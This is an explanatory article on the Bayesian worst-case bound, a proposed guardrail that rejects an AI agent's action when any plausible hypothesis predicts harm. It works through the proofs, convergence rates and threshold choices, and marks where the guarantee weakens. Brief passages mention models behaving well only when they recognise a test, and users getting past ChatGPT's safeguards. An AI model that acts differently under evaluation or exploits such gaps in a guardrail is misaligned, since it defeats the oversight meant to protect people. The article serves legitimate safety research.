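# Rejecting an AI Agent's Action When Any Plausible Hypothesis Predicts Harm: The Bayesian Worst-Case Bound

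## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

An AI agent is a program that takes actions as well as answering questions. It might run code, send messages, place orders or adjust machines. A guardrail checks each action the agent proposes before it is carried out, estimates how likely it is to cause harm, and then allows or rejects it. Nobody knows the true probability of harm, because it depends on how the world works, and the available evidence usually fits several hypotheses about that, some of which predict a lower probability of harm than others.

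The Bayesian worst-case bound is one proposal for what a guardrail should do in that position. The guardrail considers every hypothesis that is still plausible and uses the most pessimistic estimate of harm among them. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) develops this rule and proves that, under certain assumptions, the estimate is unlikely to be lower than the true probability of harm. The "oracle" in the title is a system that answers the guardrail's questions with probabilities and, unlike the agent, does not pursue goals.

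### Hypotheses, weights and harm

A hypothesis here (the paper calls it a "theory") is a complete probabilistic account of how the observations arise. It assigns a probability to any data the system might have seen, and a probability of harm to any action in any given circumstances. One hypothesis, written *i\**, is true, meaning that it generates the observations. The oracle cannot determine which one this is, so it spreads probability over all the candidates.

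Before any data come in, each hypothesis *i* has a prior weight, P(*i*). The choice of prior is up to the designer. Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, a blog post of February 2024, suggested treating hypotheses as computer programs and favouring short ones, with a prior weight proportional to 2 to the power −*L* for a program of length *L*. If *L* counts bits, a program ten bits longer than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight. Bayes' rule then turns the prior weight into a posterior weight once the data *D* have arrived:

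$$P(i \mid D) = \frac{P(i)\,P(D \mid i)}{\sum_j P(j)\,P(D \mid j)}$$

The likelihood, P(*D* | *i*), is the probability of the observed data under hypothesis *i*. The denominator only makes the weights add up to 1. A hypothesis gains weight when the data were more probable under it than under its competitors, and a hypothesis with a prior weight of zero stays at zero whatever the data.

Ordinary machine learning fits a single network to the data, but Bengio argues for keeping many hypotheses, based on the theory of causality. Even an infinite amount of passive observation can leave several causal models that fit the data but predict different results from an intervention. Ordinary training tends to settle on one of these models, so the resulting system can be confidently wrong about an action that nobody has tried before. Guardrails are needed largely for such actions.

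Harm is a yes-or-no event, H, defined as the violation of a safety specification. Bengio and colleagues leave the content of the specification open. In their simplest reading, a hypothesis gives the probability of each state that the action could lead to, a second function gives the probability that each state counts as harmful, and the harm probability is the sum of the products. If an action leads to a chemical spill with probability 0.1, a spill counts as harm with probability 0.8, and no other outcome is harmful, the harm probability is 0.08. The probability that a state counts as harmful can lie strictly between 0 and 1 because people describe what they want to avoid in vague words. Two hypotheses may agree about the chemistry and differ only over what "harm" covers, and the posterior can represent uncertainty about both outcomes and the meaning of "harm". Because H is a yes-or-no event,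 it doesn't measure severity, so a small leak and a mass poisoning both count as H = 1 unless the designer sets up separate harm events with separate limits.

### The committee

The argument for relying on the most pessimistic plausible hypothesis starts with a thought experiment in which a committee of wise people must decide whether an action is safe enough. Each member has a different theory of the world, and all the theories fit the evidence equally well. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which.

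The committee could vote, which amounts to averaging the members' harm probabilities with equal weights. That works if most members agree with the one who is right. If that member is in the minority, the other estimates outweigh the correct one. More careful inference does not fix this. In a seminar abstract, *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*, Bengio noted that even with a perfect posterior, things could go wrong if the true hypothesis is "a minority voice" about harm.

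The committee could instead adopt the highest harm probability that any member gives. This number cannot be lower than the correct member's estimate, because that estimate is among those compared. This follows without any statistics, provided that the committee includes the correct member. Statisticians call this assumption realizability, meaning that the true hypothesis is among those considered and has positive prior weight.

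One way to make that assumption safer is to include more hypotheses, but the simple version of the guardrail then fails because some of them will be implausible. If any computer program can serve as a hypothesis, then for almost any action there is some program under which it ends in disaster. A guardrail that rejected an action whenever any hypothesis predicted harm would therefore forbid almost everything.

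Bengio and colleagues rank the hypotheses by posterior weight and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. The hypotheses they keep form the plausible set, and α is the plausibility cut-off. A smaller α keeps more hypotheses. With α equal to 1, only the top-ranked hypothesis remains, and for any α above zero the set is finite even if the list of hypotheses is not. The worst-case rule rejects an action if the highest harm probability given by any hypothesis in the plausible set exceeds the rejection threshold C.

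With this repair, the argument is no longer certain to hold. An unlucky run of data can push the true hypothesis below the cut-off, and then the most pessimistic remaining hypothesis may underestimate the probability of harm. If α is small enough, the theorems limit the probability of such a run to a chosen failure probability δ.

### Three hypotheses and two verdicts

Suppose an agent that runs a chemical plant proposes to heat a reactor beyond its usual range. There are three hypotheses about the reactor: the cooling system works normally, it has lost some capacity, or a main coolant line is nearly blocked. The numbers below are invented.

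| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Likelihood of the data | Product | Posterior weight | Harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal cooling | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Reduced capacity | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Blocked line | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.6 |

The products add up to 0.05, and dividing each by that sum gives the posterior weights. Suppose the rejection threshold C is 0.05. The posterior-average rule, which is the committee's vote with unequal weights, rejects an action if the weighted average of the harm probabilities exceeds C. The average is 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.08 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.0145, so the guardrail lets the agent heat the reactor. The worst-case rule rejects the action because the highest harm probability, 0.6, exceeds C.

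Averaging is defensible. If the oracle's weights are well calibrated, about 1.5 per cent of actions in situations like this one will do harm, which is well inside the limit. But this reactor has only one cooling system, and if its line is blocked, the guardrail has just approved an action with a 60 per cent chance of harm. The worst-case rule protects against that, but because it relies on a pessimistic estimate, it is prone to over-caution, rejecting actions that are safe enough. The same table shows how this can happen. By the oracle's own weights, there is a 98 per cent chance that one of the first two hypotheses is true, in which case the real risk was at most 0.02 and the rejection was unnecessary.

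In this example, the verdict depends as much on α, which someone has to choose, as on C. The blocked-line hypothesis has a weight of 0.02 out of a total of 1, so it stays in the plausible set only if α is 0.02 or less. If α is 0.05, the hypothesis drops out, the worst case falls to 0.02, and the worst-case rule accepts the action too.

C limits the risk of a single action. An agent that takes a hundred independent actions, each with a true harm probability of 0.01, has about a 63 per cent chance of doing harm at least once. To limit the risk of a whole deployment, an operator has to account for the number of actions when setting C.

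### Where the proposal came from

Bengio first stated the rule in words, in a February 2024 post. The AI should not take an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts that the action would cause major harm, such as people's deaths. Bengio split the task into finding the plausible hypotheses and then searching among them for one that predicts harm from the proposed action.

The formula in the post differs slightly from the later rule. It calls for a search for a hypothesis whose *joint* probability with harm (its posterior weight times its harm probability) exceeds a threshold. For the blocked line that product is 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012, so with a threshold of 0.05 the search would find nothing and the reactor would heat up. Each product is one term in the posterior average, so at equal thresholds this test can never reject an action that the posterior-average rule accepts. It becomes cautious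 only with a much lower threshold. The paper's worst-case rule avoids the problem by using two numbers, α for how plausible a hypothesis must be and C for how much harm it may predict.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Bengio co-wrote, appeared in May 2024, between the post and the paper. It set out a broader framework, "guaranteed safe AI", covering a family of approaches that aim for a quantitative safety guarantee. Each approach has a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces the guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a formal proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as computing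 power grows.

The Bayesian proposal fills these slots with the weighted hypotheses, the event H and the worst-case rule. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on the verifier and take most of the rest as given. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to check, and they want level 8 or above. Level 9 is a sound bound on the probability of failure, and level 6 is probabilistic inference that becomes correct only in the limit. The worst-case bound looks close to level 9 if the posterior weights are exact, apart from the failure probability δ. It looks more like level 6 if the weights come from a neural network that only approaches the exact posterior as training goes on.

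The paper appeared as a preprint in August 2024, and Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) published a version under the same title in the proceedings of the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. The later "Scientist AI" design, which Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, also includes a guardrail that compares a predicted probability of harm with a threshold.

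### Why check each action

Developers mostly look for dangerous behaviour by testing a system before they release it. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, the post that accompanied the preprint, Bengio called such tests useful and said the law should require them, but objected that they are "spot checks". A failed test shows that something is wrong, but a system that passes may still be dangerous, because conditions in use may differ from those in the test, attackers may try things the testers never thought of, and a model may recognise a test and behave well during it. Testers also can't try every possible input, because there are far too many. Bengio and colleagues consider a smaller question, whether a particular action is safe in a particular situation, and think it more likely to be tractable.

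Dalrymple and colleagues add that any estimate from testing assumes that conditions will stay the same. A million miles without an intervention suggests that a self-driving car fails less than once in a million miles, but only if road conditions don't change. If human drivers learn to bully such cars, the estimate no longer holds. They also note that ChatGPT was evaluated for months before its release, yet users got around its safety measures within a day.

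Newer evidence supports the general worry about tests but complicates the concern that agents behave better when observed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled safety-relevant decisions in OpenAI's evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, so tests can also make a model look less safe than it is in use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test changed its score substantially, and the right and wrong purposes moved the score in opposite directions. Developers also no longer rely on fixed tests alone. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists them alongside adversarial auditing and monitoring during training and deployment.

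A run-time check only partly avoids the problem of unfamiliar situations, because the oracle also has to make predictions about new cases from past data. But its answer can reflect its uncertainty, because a dangerous hypothesis that the data have not yet ruled out stays in the plausible set and can still block the action.

### What the proposal needs

The proposal has four requirements. First, the class of hypotheses must be broad enough to contain the true one. Second, the agent needs a posterior over that class. Calculating it exactly is infeasible for a large class, so Bengio would train a neural network to approximate it, a technique called amortized inference. The error he fears most there is that the network overlooks a plausible hypothesis. Third, the harm event must be tied to what people actually mean by harm, through data that carry information about it. Bengio and colleagues leave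 making such data to future work. Fourth, a search must find the most pessimistic plausible hypothesis for every action, fast enough for the agent to wait for the result. These requirements assume a working Bayesian oracle, which is the hard part, and the paper's open problems include efficient estimation of the posterior, the search for the worst case and the effect of approximation errors.

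## Proof for independent observations

The bound is easiest to prove for i.i.d. data, where each observation is an independent draw from one unchanging distribution. An agent's observations are rarely i.i.d., because they depend on its earlier actions. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a designer could approximate i.i.d. data by running a fixed policy many times and picking recorded steps at random, but they accept that the assumption is unrealistic.

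The proof also makes three assumptions about the hypotheses. They must be countable, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. No two may assign the same probabilities to the observations. The true hypothesis *i\** must be on the list with positive prior weight. Bengio's suggestion of using computer programs as hypotheses meets the first condition, because programs are countable. But many programs compute the same distribution, so the designer would have to merge duplicates to meet the second.

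Under these conditions, the posterior weight of *i\** tends to 1 with probability 1 as observations accumulate (Proposition 3.1). The weight therefore eventually stays above one half, where no other hypothesis can match it, so *i\** has the highest weight from some number of observations N onward.

### Doob's theorem and the need for a countable list

The proof relies on a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. Suppose a hypothesis is picked at random, with the prior weights as probabilities, and then generates an endless series of observations. Doob's theorem is that, with probability 1, the posterior concentrates on that hypothesis.

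*A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full proof, which combines two ideas. The first is that, by the law of large numbers, the frequency of each kind of observation converges to its true probability, so an endless record determines the distribution. No two hypotheses share a distribution, so the record also determines the hypothesis. The second is that the posterior weight of any hypothesis is a martingale in this lottery, meaning that its expected value after the next observation equals its current value. A martingale that stays between 0 and 1 must converge. Here the limit is the probability of the hypothesis given the whole endless record, which is 1 for the hypothesis the lottery picked and 0 for every other.

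Doob's theorem holds with probability 1 over both the lottery and the data, so the posterior may still fail to converge for some hypotheses, as long as their total prior weight is zero. A guardrail has to work under the true hypothesis, *i\**, which isn't one of these exceptions because the hypotheses are countable and *i\** has positive prior weight. If the posterior had a positive chance of failing to converge when *i\** was true, the lottery would have a positive chance of picking *i\** and then producing such a failure, which contradicts the theorem. The same argument applies to every hypothesis with positive prior weight.

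### The cautious hypothesis

For a proposed action, *hᵢ* is the probability of harm under hypothesis *i*. Bengio and colleagues define a cautious hypothesis, written *ĩ* here, as one that maximizes the product of posterior weight and harm probability, P(*i* | *D*) × *hᵢ*. The guardrail rejects the action if the harm probability under *ĩ*, not the product, exceeds C.

In the reactor example, the products are 0.0009 for normal cooling, 0.0016 for reduced capacity and 0.012 for the blocked line. The blocked line is the cautious hypothesis and the estimate of harm is 0.6, so the guardrail rejects the action.

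Proposition 3.3 is that from N observations onwards the cautious estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The proof takes one line:

$$P(i^* \mid D)\,h_{\tilde{\imath}} \;\ge\; P(\tilde{\imath} \mid D)\,h_{\tilde{\imath}} \;\ge\; P(i^* \mid D)\,h_{i^*}$$

The left-hand inequality holds because *i\** has the highest posterior weight, and the right-hand one because *ĩ* maximizes the product. Dividing through by P(*i\** | *D*), which is positive, shows that *h* is at least as large for the cautious hypothesis as for the truth. A hypothesis with less weight than the truth can maximize the product only if it predicts more harm.

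Lemma 3.2 extends the same argument to any bounded, non-negative quantity that depends on the hypothesis and the data. A designer could therefore take some account of an accident's severity by using the lemma to bound the expected harm, if harm has a maximum. N depends only on the ranking of the hypotheses, so the same N works for every action the agent might propose.

Once *i\** has the highest weight, a guardrail could use the top-ranked hypothesis, whose harm probability would be exactly right. Searching for a cautious hypothesis at that stage can only raise the estimate. Any practical benefit of the search would come earlier, while a false hypothesis has the highest weight, but the proposition gives no guarantee for that period.

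The cautious estimate still helps in many such cases. It is too low only if a rival hypothesis that predicts less harm outweighs the true one by at least the ratio of their harm probabilities. If the line is in fact blocked, normal cooling would need 600 times the weight of the blocked-line hypothesis to displace it, but it has only 45 times that weight.

### What "eventually" hides

The protection is much weaker when the harm probabilities are close together. Suppose the true hypothesis has a posterior weight of 0.3 and assigns harm a probability of 0.5, while a false one has a weight of 0.7 and assigns harm a probability of 0.3. The products of weight and harm probability are 0.15 and 0.21, so the false hypothesis is the "cautious" one and the estimate is 0.3. If C is 0.4, the guardrail accepts the action even though its true probability of harm is 0.5.

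The posterior average in this example is 0.36, so the cautious estimate is less cautious than the average. The worst-case rule would give 0.5 if α is 0.3 or less.

More data would eventually correct the mistake, but the theorem gives no way to tell when it has. N depends on the true hypothesis and on the particular run of data. It also depends on future observations, because it is the point after which the true hypothesis always stays ahead. The true hypothesis might be ahead after 100 observations and behind after 120. Proposition 3.3 doesn't even give a failure probability δ for a given number of observations.

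This bound holds only after enough data, no matter how exactly the oracle computes its weights. In the August 2024 post, Bengio wrote that the wider approach needs "only" unlimited computing power in the limit, not unlimited data, but that is a fair description only of approximating a posterior with a neural network.

### How fast false hypotheses fade

The length of the dangerous stage depends on how quickly the data separate the true hypothesis from its rivals. The natural measure of this separation is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the true hypothesis's posterior weight to a rival's. The log-odds start at the logarithm of the ratio of the prior weights, and each observation *z* adds the logarithm of P*ᵢ\**(*z*) / P*ᵢ*(*z*), the ratio of its probability under the true hypothesis to its probability under the rival.

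The average size of that addition, when the truth generates the data, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the rival from the truth:

$$\mathrm{KL}(i^* \,\|\, i) = \sum_z P_{i^*}(z)\,\log\frac{P_{i^*}(z)}{P_i(z)}$$

For continuous data, an integral replaces the sum. The divergence is zero if the two hypotheses assign the same probabilities to all observations, and positive otherwise. So the expected log-odds rise steadily against every distinct rival, and the odds typically grow exponentially, though the exponent can be tiny. This fits what Bengio expected in his February post, that the set of plausible hypotheses would shrink "exponentially, in general".

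For an event with probability *p* under the truth and *q* under the rival, the divergence is *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)). The table applies this formula to invented cases. The last column gives the number of observations needed for the expected log-odds to go from even odds to 99 to 1 in favour of the truth.

| Where the two hypotheses differ | Truth | Rival | Divergence per observation | Observations needed |
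|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common event | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.087 | 53 |
| The same event, but only after an action that appears once in 10,000 observations | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0000087 | 530,000 |
| A rare event | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0014 | 3,300 |
| A very rare event | 0.000001 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000014 | 3.3 million |

These numbers are a problem for a guardrail, which matters most for rare disasters and for actions the agent has hardly ever tried. In both situations the hypotheses agree on nearly all the data, so one that underestimates the harm can keep its weight for a very long time.

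Individual results can also differ widely from the average by chance. In the rare-event case, each accident multiplies the odds of the true hypothesis by ten, and each observation without an accident lowers them slightly. There is about a 4 per cent chance that 3,300 observations will include no accidents. In that case, the odds would be nearly 20 to 1 in favour of the rival and, if the accident is itself the harm, the cautious estimate would be 0.0001, a tenth of the true probability.

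Bengio and colleagues do not prove a rate of convergence, but note that one would follow from the central limit theorem if the variance of the log-odds increments were finite and bounded across all hypotheses. The proposition does not require this condition, but then an infinite list of hypotheses can include rivals whose divergence from the truth is arbitrarily close to zero.

*MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* (Poland and Hutter, 2006) shows how such crowding can affect a forecaster that always relies on the top-ranked hypothesis. In one example, the truth is a fair coin and the rivals are coins that land heads with probability 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, approaching 1/2. All the coins have equal prior weight. The sum of the forecaster's expected squared errors over all time grows in proportion to the number of coins, and with about a million coins it is at least 12,000. For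 a forecaster that averages over the whole posterior, the sum is less than 14, because it is at most the logarithm of one over the truth's prior weight.

Most of the error in the coin example occurs very late, when the top-ranked coin is wrong but almost fair. This hardly affects predictions of coin tosses, but it might affect the harm bound, because the proof requires the true hypothesis to rank first. Another hypothesis that makes nearly the same predictions about the observations can still give a very different probability of harm.

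Poland and Hutter also proved that the slow case is avoided, and the total error falls to the order of the logarithm, if hypotheses of similar weight are not bunched too closely around the truth. Their result gives no useful bound when the prior weights come from the lengths of the shortest programs, which is close to the prior Bengio suggested. A designer who wants a good rate might choose weights that fall off faster. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) describes a 1991 result of this kind by Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover. It requires that the prior weights still have a finite sum after each is raised to some power below 1, and that the prior puts enough weight close to the truth.

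### When the hypotheses cannot be listed

Many statistical models have a parameter that can take any value in a continuous range, such as the average time before a pump fails. The possible values are uncountable, and a smooth prior gives each one a weight of zero, so Doob's theorem no longer guarantees its result for the particular hypothesis that is true.

How much this matters depends on the model. In an extreme case Miller mentions, the prior puts all its weight on one value. Doob's theorem still applies, but the posterior is wrong if the truth is any other value. With finitely many parameters and a prior density that is positive everywhere, the exceptions have zero volume, although the theorem provides no way to check whether a given value is among them. If such a model is also smooth enough, the posterior approaches a bell curve around the true value, and by the Bernstein–von Mises theorem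 its width shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations.

When a model has infinitely many parameters, the posterior can settle on a false distribution. The statistician David Freedman constructed a prior in 1963 for which this happens. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) recounts the objection that one had to know the truth to build the prior. Freedman answered this objection with a theorem in 1965. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) restate the theorem for distributions over the whole numbers in *Schnorr Randomness and Effective Bayesian Consistency and Inconsistency*. In their version, the pairs of a prior and a truth for which the posterior converges correctly are topologically negligible among all such pairs. This doesn't contradict Doob, because for any given prior, the truths for which the posterior fails to converge correctly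 have a total prior probability of zero. The two theorems use different notions of "almost all", and neither establishes what happens for one particular truth.

The best-known examples of failure are those that Persi Diaconis and David Freedman published in 1986. *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (Linero, 2026) describes one that an analyst could easily run into, and that Linero once came across as a reviewer. The analyst starts with a guess at the distribution of some continuous quantity and uses the data to estimate how far to trust the guess. The prior gives positive probability to the neighbourhood of every distribution, but it can generate only discrete distributions, so under the model some values should repeat. Continuous data never repeat, and the only explanation available under the model is that the guess deserves more trust. Depending on the prior for the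 amount of trust, the posterior may converge to the truth, to a blend of the truth and the guess, or to the guess alone.

Lorraine Schwartz found a condition in 1965 that rules out such failures. The prior must give positive probability to the hypotheses within any Kullback–Leibler divergence of the truth, however small. The posterior then concentrates around the truth. Miller's *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) notes that this guarantee, unlike Doob's theorem, has no unidentified exceptions. Linero's prior doesn't meet the condition, since no discrete distribution has a finite divergence from a continuous truth.

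Even Schwartz's theorem would not be enough for the harm bound, because it places the weight near the truth, and the proof of Proposition 3.3 needs the true hypothesis itself to have the highest weight. A version for uncountable classes would need a further assumption, such as that hypotheses making similar predictions about the observations also give similar probabilities of harm.

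## Proof for observations that depend on one another

An agent's observations usually depend on its earlier actions. To cover this, Bengio and colleagues let each hypothesis assign probabilities to whole sequences of observations, so the probability of the next observation can depend on everything before it, including the agent's own actions. The proof still requires a countable list of hypotheses and positive prior weight on the true one. The designer no longer has to merge hypotheses that make identical predictions.

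The proof for i.i.d. data relied on the true hypothesis eventually ranking first. With dependent data that may never happen, because two hypotheses can disagree about the first observation and agree about all the others. Their weights then stay the same after the first observation. The new proof requires only that the weight of the true hypothesis never falls too far. The bound applies from the first observation, with a stated failure probability δ.

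### Why the truth rarely loses much weight

Let *D*ₜ be the first *t* observations and let *W*ₜ = 1/P(*i\** | *D*ₜ), the inverse of the true hypothesis's posterior weight. *W* is large when the true hypothesis looks implausible. By Lemma 4.1, *W* is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected value after the next observation is never higher than its present value.

For example, suppose the true hypothesis has weight 0.2 and its only rival has 0.8. The true hypothesis gives a 0.5 probability of an alarm in the next hour, and the rival gives 0.25. By Bayes' rule, an alarm would raise the true hypothesis's weight to 1/3, and an hour without one would lower it to 1/7. *W*, the inverse of that weight, would therefore move from 5 to either 3 or 7. Each outcome has probability 0.5 because the alarm follows the true hypothesis's probabilities, so the expected value of *W* is still 5.

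For the general proof, let *pⱼ*(*z*) be the probability that hypothesis *j* gives to the next observation *z*, given the data so far. Bayes' rule gives

$$W_{t+1} = \frac{\sum_j P(j \mid D_t)\,p_j(z)}{P(i^* \mid D_t)\,p_{i^*}(z)}$$

To find the expected value, multiply by the true probability of *z* and add up over every *z* that the truth allows. The true probability cancels, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[W_{t+1} \mid D_t] = W_t \sum_j P(j \mid D_t) \sum_z p_j(z) \;\le\; W_t$$

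The inequality holds because each inner sum is at most 1 and the posterior weights add up to 1. It is strict if an observation has probability 0 under the truth but positive probability under some rival with positive weight. For example, if an alarm had probability 0 under the truth and 0.5 under the rival, the hour would certainly pass without an alarm, and *W* would drop from 5 to 3.

The next step uses an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. If a supermartingale is never negative, the probability that it *ever* reaches a level λ is at most its starting value divided by λ. Bengio and colleagues explain this by treating *W* as the price of a stock that nobody can expect to make money by holding. Suppose a trader buys a share and plans to sell if the price ever reaches 20 times what it cost. The chance of that is at most 1 in 20, because if it were greater, the trader would make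 an expected profit even if the share were worthless in every other case.

*W* starts at 1/P(*i\**). Setting λ to 1/(δP(*i\**)) gives Proposition 4.2, that with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$P(i^* \mid D_t) \;\ge\; \delta\,P(i^*) \quad \text{for all } t$$

If the true hypothesis starts with a weight of 0.2, there is at most a 5 per cent chance that its weight ever falls below 0.01.

A guardrail needs the limit to hold for all *t* because it makes thousands of decisions. The simpler Markov inequality gives the same limit for any one moment fixed in advance, but the chance of at least one bad moment across all those decisions could be much larger. Ville's inequality covers all moments together, which is equivalent to a guarantee at any stopping time that depends on the data, as Waudby-Smith and Ramdas note in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020). An agent therefore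 can't get round the limit by waiting until the posterior happens to favour a dangerous plan. It also can't discredit the true hypothesis by choosing which experiments to run, because the supermartingale inequality holds whatever the agent does next, provided the oracle sees all the results.

The limit in Proposition 4.2 can hardly be improved. Bengio and colleagues show this with two hypotheses about a sequence of zeros and ones. The first digit is a 1 with probability δ under the truth and with certainty under the rival. Both hypotheses treat all later digits as tosses of a fair coin. If δ = 0.05 and the truth has a prior weight of 0.01, then with probability 0.05 the first digit is a 1 and the truth's weight falls to about 0.000505, just above the floor of 0.0005. It then stays there, because the later digits don't help distinguish the hypotheses. As the truth's prior weight approaches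 zero, the ratio of its new weight to its prior weight approaches δ.

### From the weight to the harm bound

A hypothesis is in the plausible set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and the hypotheses ranked above it. That combined weight never exceeds 1, so any hypothesis with a weight of at least α is in the set. If α is less than δP(*i\**), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the true hypothesis always stays above α (Proposition 4.2), so the hypothesis never leaves the plausible set (Proposition 4.4).

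While the truth is in the set, the committee argument gives the harm bound, Proposition 4.5:

$$h_{i^*} \;\le\; \max_{i \,\in\, \text{plausible set}} h_i \quad \text{for all } t \text{ and every proposed action}$$

So with probability at least 1 − δ, a guardrail that follows the worst-case rule never accepts an action whose true harm probability exceeds C. δ is the maximum chance that the protection fails at any point in the deployment, not an error rate per action. Errors may come in clusters. In the example with the zeros and ones, an unlucky first digit would damage every later estimate.

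Proposition 4.5 also covers independent data, which are a special case of dependent data. Unlike the i.i.d. bound, it applies during the early period when a false hypothesis may still rank first.

Proposition 4.4 comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which studies a program that learns to act like a human demonstrator without ever starting over. The program keeps a plausible set of models of the demonstrator, defined in the same way, and chooses each action with the *lowest* probability that any of those models gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act. The paper uses the same supermartingale to prove that the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/P(*i\**).

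The membership rule also keeps the plausible set finite. Hypotheses join in order of decreasing weight, and each new member must supply at least a share α of the running total that includes it, so it multiplies the previous total by at least 1/(1 − α). The total starts at the weight of the top hypothesis and can't pass 1, so only finitely many can join. A simpler argument shows that the set has at most 1/α members. The *n*th hypothesis has the smallest weight of the first *n*, so its share of their total is at most 1/*n*, and that share must be at least α for it to join.

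Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, used a different set. Their agent also plans for the worst case, but it adds hypotheses in descending order of posterior weight until they cover a fixed share β of the posterior, such as 95 per cent. In the reactor example, this would exclude the blocked-line hypothesis, because the other two cover 98 per cent. A β of at least 1 − δP(*i\**) would give the same protection as Proposition 4.4, but the set could become very large. Suppose one hypothesis has weight 0.9 and a million others share the remaining 0.1 equally. If δ is 0.05 and the true hypothesis has prior weight 0.001, β must be at least 0.99995, so the set must include nearly all of the million. The plausible set with α just below 0.00005 contains only the top hypothesis.

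### Thresholds for the product and the average

Proposition 4.2 also leads to a bound that needs no plausible set. While the truth's weight stays above its floor, the product of its weight and its harm probability is at least δP(*i\**) × *h*ᵢ\*. The largest such product over all hypotheses can't be smaller than the truth's own. Dividing by δP(*i\**) gives Proposition 4.3, which also holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ:

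$$h_{i^*} \;\le\; \sup_i \frac{P(i \mid D_t)\,h_i}{\delta\,P(i^*)}$$

Bengio and colleagues call this the weak bound because the division can make it much larger than 1. In the reactor example, the blocked-line hypothesis has the largest product, 0.012. If the line is blocked, the true hypothesis has prior weight 0.1, and with δ = 0.05 the bound is 0.012/(0.1 × 0.05) = 2.4. This gives no information, since every probability is at most 1.

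In February 2024, Bengio proposed a test that searches for a hypothesis whose posterior weight times harm probability exceeds a threshold. The weak bound shows how low that threshold would have to be. If it is C × δ × P(*i\**), any action that passes has a true harm probability of at most C, except with probability δ.

The posterior-average rule can have the same guarantee as the worst-case rule if the designer lowers the threshold far enough. The average adds up each hypothesis's posterior weight times the harm probability it predicts. It is therefore at least as large as the true hypothesis's own product, which is at least δP(*i\**) × *h*ᵢ\*. If the average is no higher than C × δ × P(*i\**), the true harm probability is no higher than C. With C = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and a prior weight of 0.001, the new threshold is 5 × 10⁻⁷.

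A threshold that low would make the guardrail almost useless for ordinary work. Suppose every hypothesis gives an action a one-in-a-million chance of doing harm. The average is 10⁻⁶, so the guardrail rejects the action, although C allows a risk 10,000 times as large. The worst-case rule accepts it, because the highest estimate in the plausible set is also 10⁻⁶. Under the lowered average threshold, a single hypothesis that predicts certain harm is also enough to block an action, even if its posterior weight is only 10⁻⁶. Under the worst-case rule, a hypothesis with that weight will usually be too improbable to enter the plausible set.

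The average may still be easier to compute. Bengio and colleagues expect the plausible set to be much harder to approximate than the posterior alone.

### Choosing α

Every guarantee so far depends on P(*i\**), the prior weight of the true hypothesis, but nobody knows which hypothesis that is. If the list of hypotheses is finite, the designer can use the smallest prior weight on it. In the reactor example that is 0.1, so for δ = 0.05 any α below 0.005 is small enough, whichever hypothesis is true. If the line was blocked, an α of 0.05, which let the agent heat the reactor, would guarantee only that the failure probability is at most 0.05/0.1, or one half.

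An infinite list of hypotheses has no smallest weight, because the weights must add up to 1 and so some are arbitrarily close to zero. The designer therefore has to guess how small the true hypothesis's weight might be. For δ = 0.05, the table gives the value that α must stay below and the largest number of hypotheses that a plausible set could contain with α near that value.

| Prior weight of the truth | α must be below | Largest possible plausible set |
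|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 200 |
| 0.001 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 20,000 |
| 2⁻²⁰ (20 bits) | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 21 million |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ (100 bits) | 4 × 10⁻³² | 2.5 × 10³¹ |

The last two rows use the prior based on program length that Bengio suggested. A hundred bits is only about 13 characters of ordinary text, and a useful description of a chemical plant would need far more. For a program of 1,000 bits, α would have to be below about 5 × 10⁻³⁰³. The plausible set is usually much smaller than the maximum, since the data may have ruled out most of the candidates. But a cut-off this low excludes hardly any candidates until the data rule them out, so the guardrail may block many safe actions.

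Program length also depends on the programming language, and Cohen and colleagues see no clear criteria for choosing one. If the true hypothesis is 20 bits longer in one language than in another, α has to be about a million times smaller with the first language.

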